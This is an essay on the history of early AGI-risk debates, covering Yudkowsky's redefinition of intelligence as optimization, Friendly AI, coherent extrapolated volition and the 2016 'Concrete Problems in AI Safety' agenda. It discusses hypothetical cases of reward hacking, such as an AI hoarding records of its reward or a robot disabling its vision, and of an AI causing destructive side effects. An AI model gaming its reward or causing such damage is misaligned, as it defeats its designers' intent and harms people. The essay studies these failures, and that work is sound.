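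Many definitions of intelligence already mentioned achieving goals, but Yudkowsky thought the word "goal" made people imagine somebody who wants something, and then wonder whether the AI would choose wiser goals or realise that its programmers had meant something else. He found that these questions made no sense when applied to a process that merely narrows the future to certain outcomes. When he looked again at his 1997 design, he saw that, as far as it was coherent, it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He was embarrassed to have missed this for six years.

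In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the realisation to late 2002 and says he then stopped thinking he was ready to write code. If his account is accurate, a new description of intelligence changed both what he expected a machine to do and his own plans. Hardly anyone else in these debates reported a similar change.

### What he had written at the time

His own earlier writing complicates this story. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explains goals using a thermostat that turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72. He says that it steers the room towards "a particular volume of phase space" (phase space is the set of all possible physical states). This is very close to the idea of squeezing the future into a narrow region, and he published it more than a year before the insight.

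The 2001 text also describes the danger. Yudkowsky mentions a sceptic who imagines an AI turning the whole Solar System into computers because it was asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky answers that we recognise this as unfriendly because of complicated machinery in our own minds, and that an AI that fully understood this machinery might not need a compromise.

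He also divides building a Friendly AI into three problems: getting the AI to make the right decisions, to be able to learn what the right decisions are, and to want to learn them. He considers only the last unique to Friendly AI. Bensinger later made nearly the same distinction famous with the genie that knows but doesn't care. So one of the most useful ideas in the debate did not depend on the change of definition.

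The later account could still be true, because a person can write down a correct description and only later apply it to his own plans. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had never before *admitted* what his old design would do, but he may already have had the means to work it out. His memory is weak evidence for the order of events, though. He said he couldn't bear to reread his old writing, people who had been there had already corrected him once, and he wasn't sure in which year things had happened. In a comment on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader recalled that the change had mostly come about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared.

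Yudkowsky's message to SL4 on 29 December 2004 is better evidence, because he wrote it only two years after the event. Justin Corwin, who was working on a commercial AI project, had written that people could not predict transhuman intelligence at all. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky replied that he used to say the same when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. He said he would now start an AI only if he had made a strong prediction about its effects. This supports his claim that he had changed his mind about what intelligence was and had become more cautious.

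Yudkowsky (2004) also uses the new vocabulary in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warning readers that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence". The essay is about what task to give such a process. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. If the answer was too unclear, a young AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

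Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal looks more like an improvement on his earlier idea than a consequence of the new definition. It fits the definition well, because it treats the process and its task as separate. But he had already based *Creating Friendly AI* on what he called volition, which meant fulfilling people's requests and protecting them from harm they hadn't chosen.

Even if the new description was decisive, the mailing lists were only partly responsible for it. An argument with a reader earlier in 2002 had failed to produce it. Emil Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky's design for an AI was too close to a human mind. Yudkowsky invented the phrase "Completely Alien Mind Design" for the alternative and dismissed it as probably too hard for people to build. But he had been comparing intelligence with evolution for the paper that he and Goertzel argued over that April. He took two of the three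 examples he needed from that paper and the third from the story.

### Whether the new words helped anyone else

Roko, who objected to utility functions in the comments on the same essay, thought that most of the singularity community had followed Yudkowsky in talking about optimization. Another reader didn't see why the new description was important, and suggested this was because they had always thought of AI in terms of equations and algorithms. If that is typical, the new description helped most with people who had been picturing an AI as a kind of person. This mattered because many of them expected the AI to become kind as it became clever. The people in cousin_it's conversations gave up that expectation once they had to discuss a paperclip machine instead of an "intelligence".

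But the old belief in universal values could also be restated in the new words. In *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, an imaginary dialogue, a superintelligence from 2100 tells "EY" that the universe is a really powerful optimization process. It concludes that there are universal values and that the purpose of everything is to create beauty. Although the dialogue is a joke, it fairly shows that the term "optimization process" leaves open whether some outcomes are worth aiming for regardless of what anyone wants.

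*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* offers a serious philosophical version of this argument, using Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. If he were fully rational, the argument goes, he would start to care about Tuesdays too, and a superintelligence might likewise correct its foolish goals. Someone who calls the machine an optimization process can reply that it would have no reason to correct them. The two sides would then expect different behaviour from the machine, so the change of words has exposed a disagreement about machines without settling it.

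### Work that might have come sooner

If anyone lost years to an argument about intelligence, it was probably Yudkowsky. In the 2004 message to SL4, he wrote that the more people make you argue over a question, the more you focus on it, even if it is the wrong question. He thought he would have been just as mistaken about kindly superintelligences if people on the Extropians list hadn't kept challenging him. He instead blamed the relatives who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. In resisting them, he had overcommitted to the opposite view, which he later applied to AI.

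By his own account, a dispute over a definition did do harm, but it took place at home rather than on a mailing list. People can't reliably judge what they would have believed if they'd had a different childhood. Still, he didn't blame the list, even though he was warning Corwin about the dangers of arguing and had every reason to blame it.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky complained about a different waste of time, arguing over what a Friendly AI should do for us. He told readers to beware of things that are fun to argue, and compared people who enjoyed this question to revolutionaries who sit in cafés and write constitutions. He thought the hard part was designing a goal that a self-modifying AI would keep and that wouldn't destroy humanity along the way, and that everyone was neglecting it because it was harder to talk about.

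Some readers thought too little had been defined. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, one said the warnings would need at least a formal definition of "Friendly" to be worth taking seriously. Another complained that hundreds of posts had used the term but none seemed to explain it. Yudkowsky directed them to the 2004 essay.

The treatment of critics may have done more harm than the time spent on definitions. When *Magical Categories* reprinted Hibbard's objections about smiling faces, Yudkowsky remarked that people don't have to pass a professional test before they may talk about AI morality. The remark did little to encourage collaboration, although the two had a testable question. Someone could have trained a small network to recognise smiles, searched for the pictures it scored highest, and checked whether they showed people. They would have learned little about a superintelligence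 from a small network of that time, but the experiment would have replaced some of the accusations. Hibbard kept working on the subject, however. He published his proof about Legg and Hutter's measure after his 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky, and he could have run the experiment himself.

Legg made the most practical criticism, telling Yudkowsky that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He added that Yudkowsky's institute was one small group among many, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was the problem of building an AI, with large parts of the design space ruled out as unstable, rather than a module to be added later. Goertzel pointed out that trying to understand AI before building it was called theoretical AI research, and that plenty of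 academics did it.

In 2004 Yudkowsky resolved to use only algorithms that he understood in advance, which ruled out much of what later worked. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists, among the easy ways to wipe out humanity, combining things found by trial and error without knowing why they work. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well. A group that refuses to build such systems has less reason to study how to make them safe, so the refusal is a plausible source of delay in alignment research.

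The *definition* of intelligence is less clearly responsible. Yudkowsky avoided poorly understood methods because he thought a single mistake could kill everyone. Someone who defined intelligence as learning, as Voss did, could have adopted the same rule for the same reason. The optimizer picture may have contributed more subtly. It shows an AI as a model of the world with a utility function in the middle, so people ask which function to put there. Developers today instead train a network and then try to find out what preferences it has learned, a stage the picture leaves out.

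Two of the 2004 essay's main examples involve reward or training. In one, people reward an AI by pressing a button when they are pleased, and the AI fills the Solar System with ever larger records of its reward. In 2016, MIRI issued a report called "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which Yudkowsky wrote with three co-authors. So the group had not forgotten learning systems, though by then other people were studying their safety too.

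### An agenda that didn't define intelligence

The definitions may also have made little difference either way. The best reason to think so comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues looked for problems that were immediately ready for experiments. They defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. That definition applies to a vacuum cleaner as well as to a superintelligence, so they could leave "intelligence" undefined.

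They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Several of them resemble cases that people already knew from the older debates.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Similar older case |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | The AI that uses up the Solar System to solve a mathematics problem (2001) |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | The AI with the reward button (2004) |
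| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object | The young AI that calls a programmer when it is unsure (2004) |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | None that is obvious |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor | The AI that learns about smiles from people and makes tiny faces (2003–2006) |

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that this agenda made the philosophical worries of Bostrom and Yudkowsky operational. The table supports that for some of the problems. Amodei and colleagues found a large existing literature on exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, where a designer has chosen the wrong objective. The older debates had most to offer on these last two problems because they were full of examples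 of wrong objectives. But none of these examples depends on a particular definition of intelligence, and the one about the Solar System predates Yudkowsky's new description.

The agenda still involved some arguments about meaning. To penalise a robot for side effects, a programmer has to say what counts as changing the environment. If the robot is penalised for any difference from the starting state, it will try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

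Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot's influence, as measured by empowerment, which is how precisely an agent can control what happens next, counted in bits. A robot with one button that can cut off the electricity to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment, because it can only press or not press. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power has the same weakness, as the example of the AI with the coin showed. Amodei and colleagues wanted a measure for training a robot, so they could reject one that let the robot do damage. People on the mailing lists seldom needed a definition of intelligence for a particular task, so they seldom had a similar reason to reject one.

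"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested why researchers had paid so little attention to side effects and reward hacking. Side effects are more likely in complex environments, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat on its reward in a dangerous way. If so, people debating AGI risk in 2002 lacked machines suitable for studying these problems, and better definitions would not have changed that. The paper also argued that discussion of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, so it restated the worry in ordinary machine learning terms that other researchers could work with.

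The agenda had its own critics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to look for what the original framework doesn't properly address. Its objection concerns how AI systems fail in practice, which people can examine without returning to the definition of intelligence.

### Few people and little money

Dependence on one donor probably limited the early institute's research more than any quarrel did. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) found no general agreement on what the field's research problems were, despite several attempts to make them technical. The field was still small in 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* called AI safety a nascent community and noted that it had no independent conference, only workshops at larger ones.

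Historians and critics of the field give more weight to the community around the ideas. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how AI safety concepts spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites that study's findings that close networks and shared jargon gave the community influence but risked making everyone think alike. Some of the jargon came from the old arguments about intelligence, so those arguments may have helped hold the group together while making it harder for others to join.

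*Whose Safety?* (2026) is more hostile. It follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace AI safety to a group of ideologies, including Extropianism and singularitarianism, that they connect with eugenics. On this view, the early debates did the most harm by influencing whose safety people thought about. That is a serious charge about the field's priorities, but the origins of a belief, such as the belief that an AI may game its reward, don't show whether it is true.

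Ideas about AGI risk reached powerful people despite vague definitions. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Bostrom set aside the older arguments for a coming singularity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts, which suggested "human-level machine intelligence" by about the middle of the century. *Making AI Inevitable* suggests that many of those experts already held singularitarian views. Several of the researchers Kruel wrote to had said that "human-level" had no clear meaning, yet the book became a bestseller and won praise from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

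### What people could have done in 2002

The warning about AI didn't depend on the mailing lists. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that machines would come closer to dominating people as they became more capable. Someone would surely have raised the subject again as AI improved. But a published warning wasn't enough to make people work on the problem. Wiener's essay was 36 years old when Yudkowsky decided to build a superintelligence as fast as possible.

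If everyone on SL4 had agreed on a definition of intelligence in 2002, they would still have disagreed about whether anyone could train an AI to have good aims. They would also still have had very little money and no language model to test.

But they could have run simple experiments. The programs in *AI Safety Gridworlds* learn to move around small boards of squares, and reinforcement learning on such boards was a textbook exercise in the 1990s. Suppose a program earns 10 points for reaching a door and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes three steps but breaks a vase, and the route around the vase takes five. The program scores 7 for the direct route and 5 for the other, so it learns to break the vase. If its makers count a broken vase as a loss of 10 but left that out of the program's scoring, they would score the routes at −3 and 5. The gap between its score and theirs measures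 how badly they specified the task.

A student could have written this program in a few days in 2002. It would have given Hibbard and Yudkowsky a machine to make predictions about, though it wouldn't have shown what a superintelligence would do. Researchers at DeepMind published their set of boards fifteen years later. This is the best candidate for work that came late, though neither a shortage of money nor a shortage of computing power can explain the delay. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests a likelier reason. People worried about AI built their own intellectual world, which let them escape some of academia's baggage but perhaps lost them some of its strengths. Somebody in a university department would probably have asked them for an experiment.
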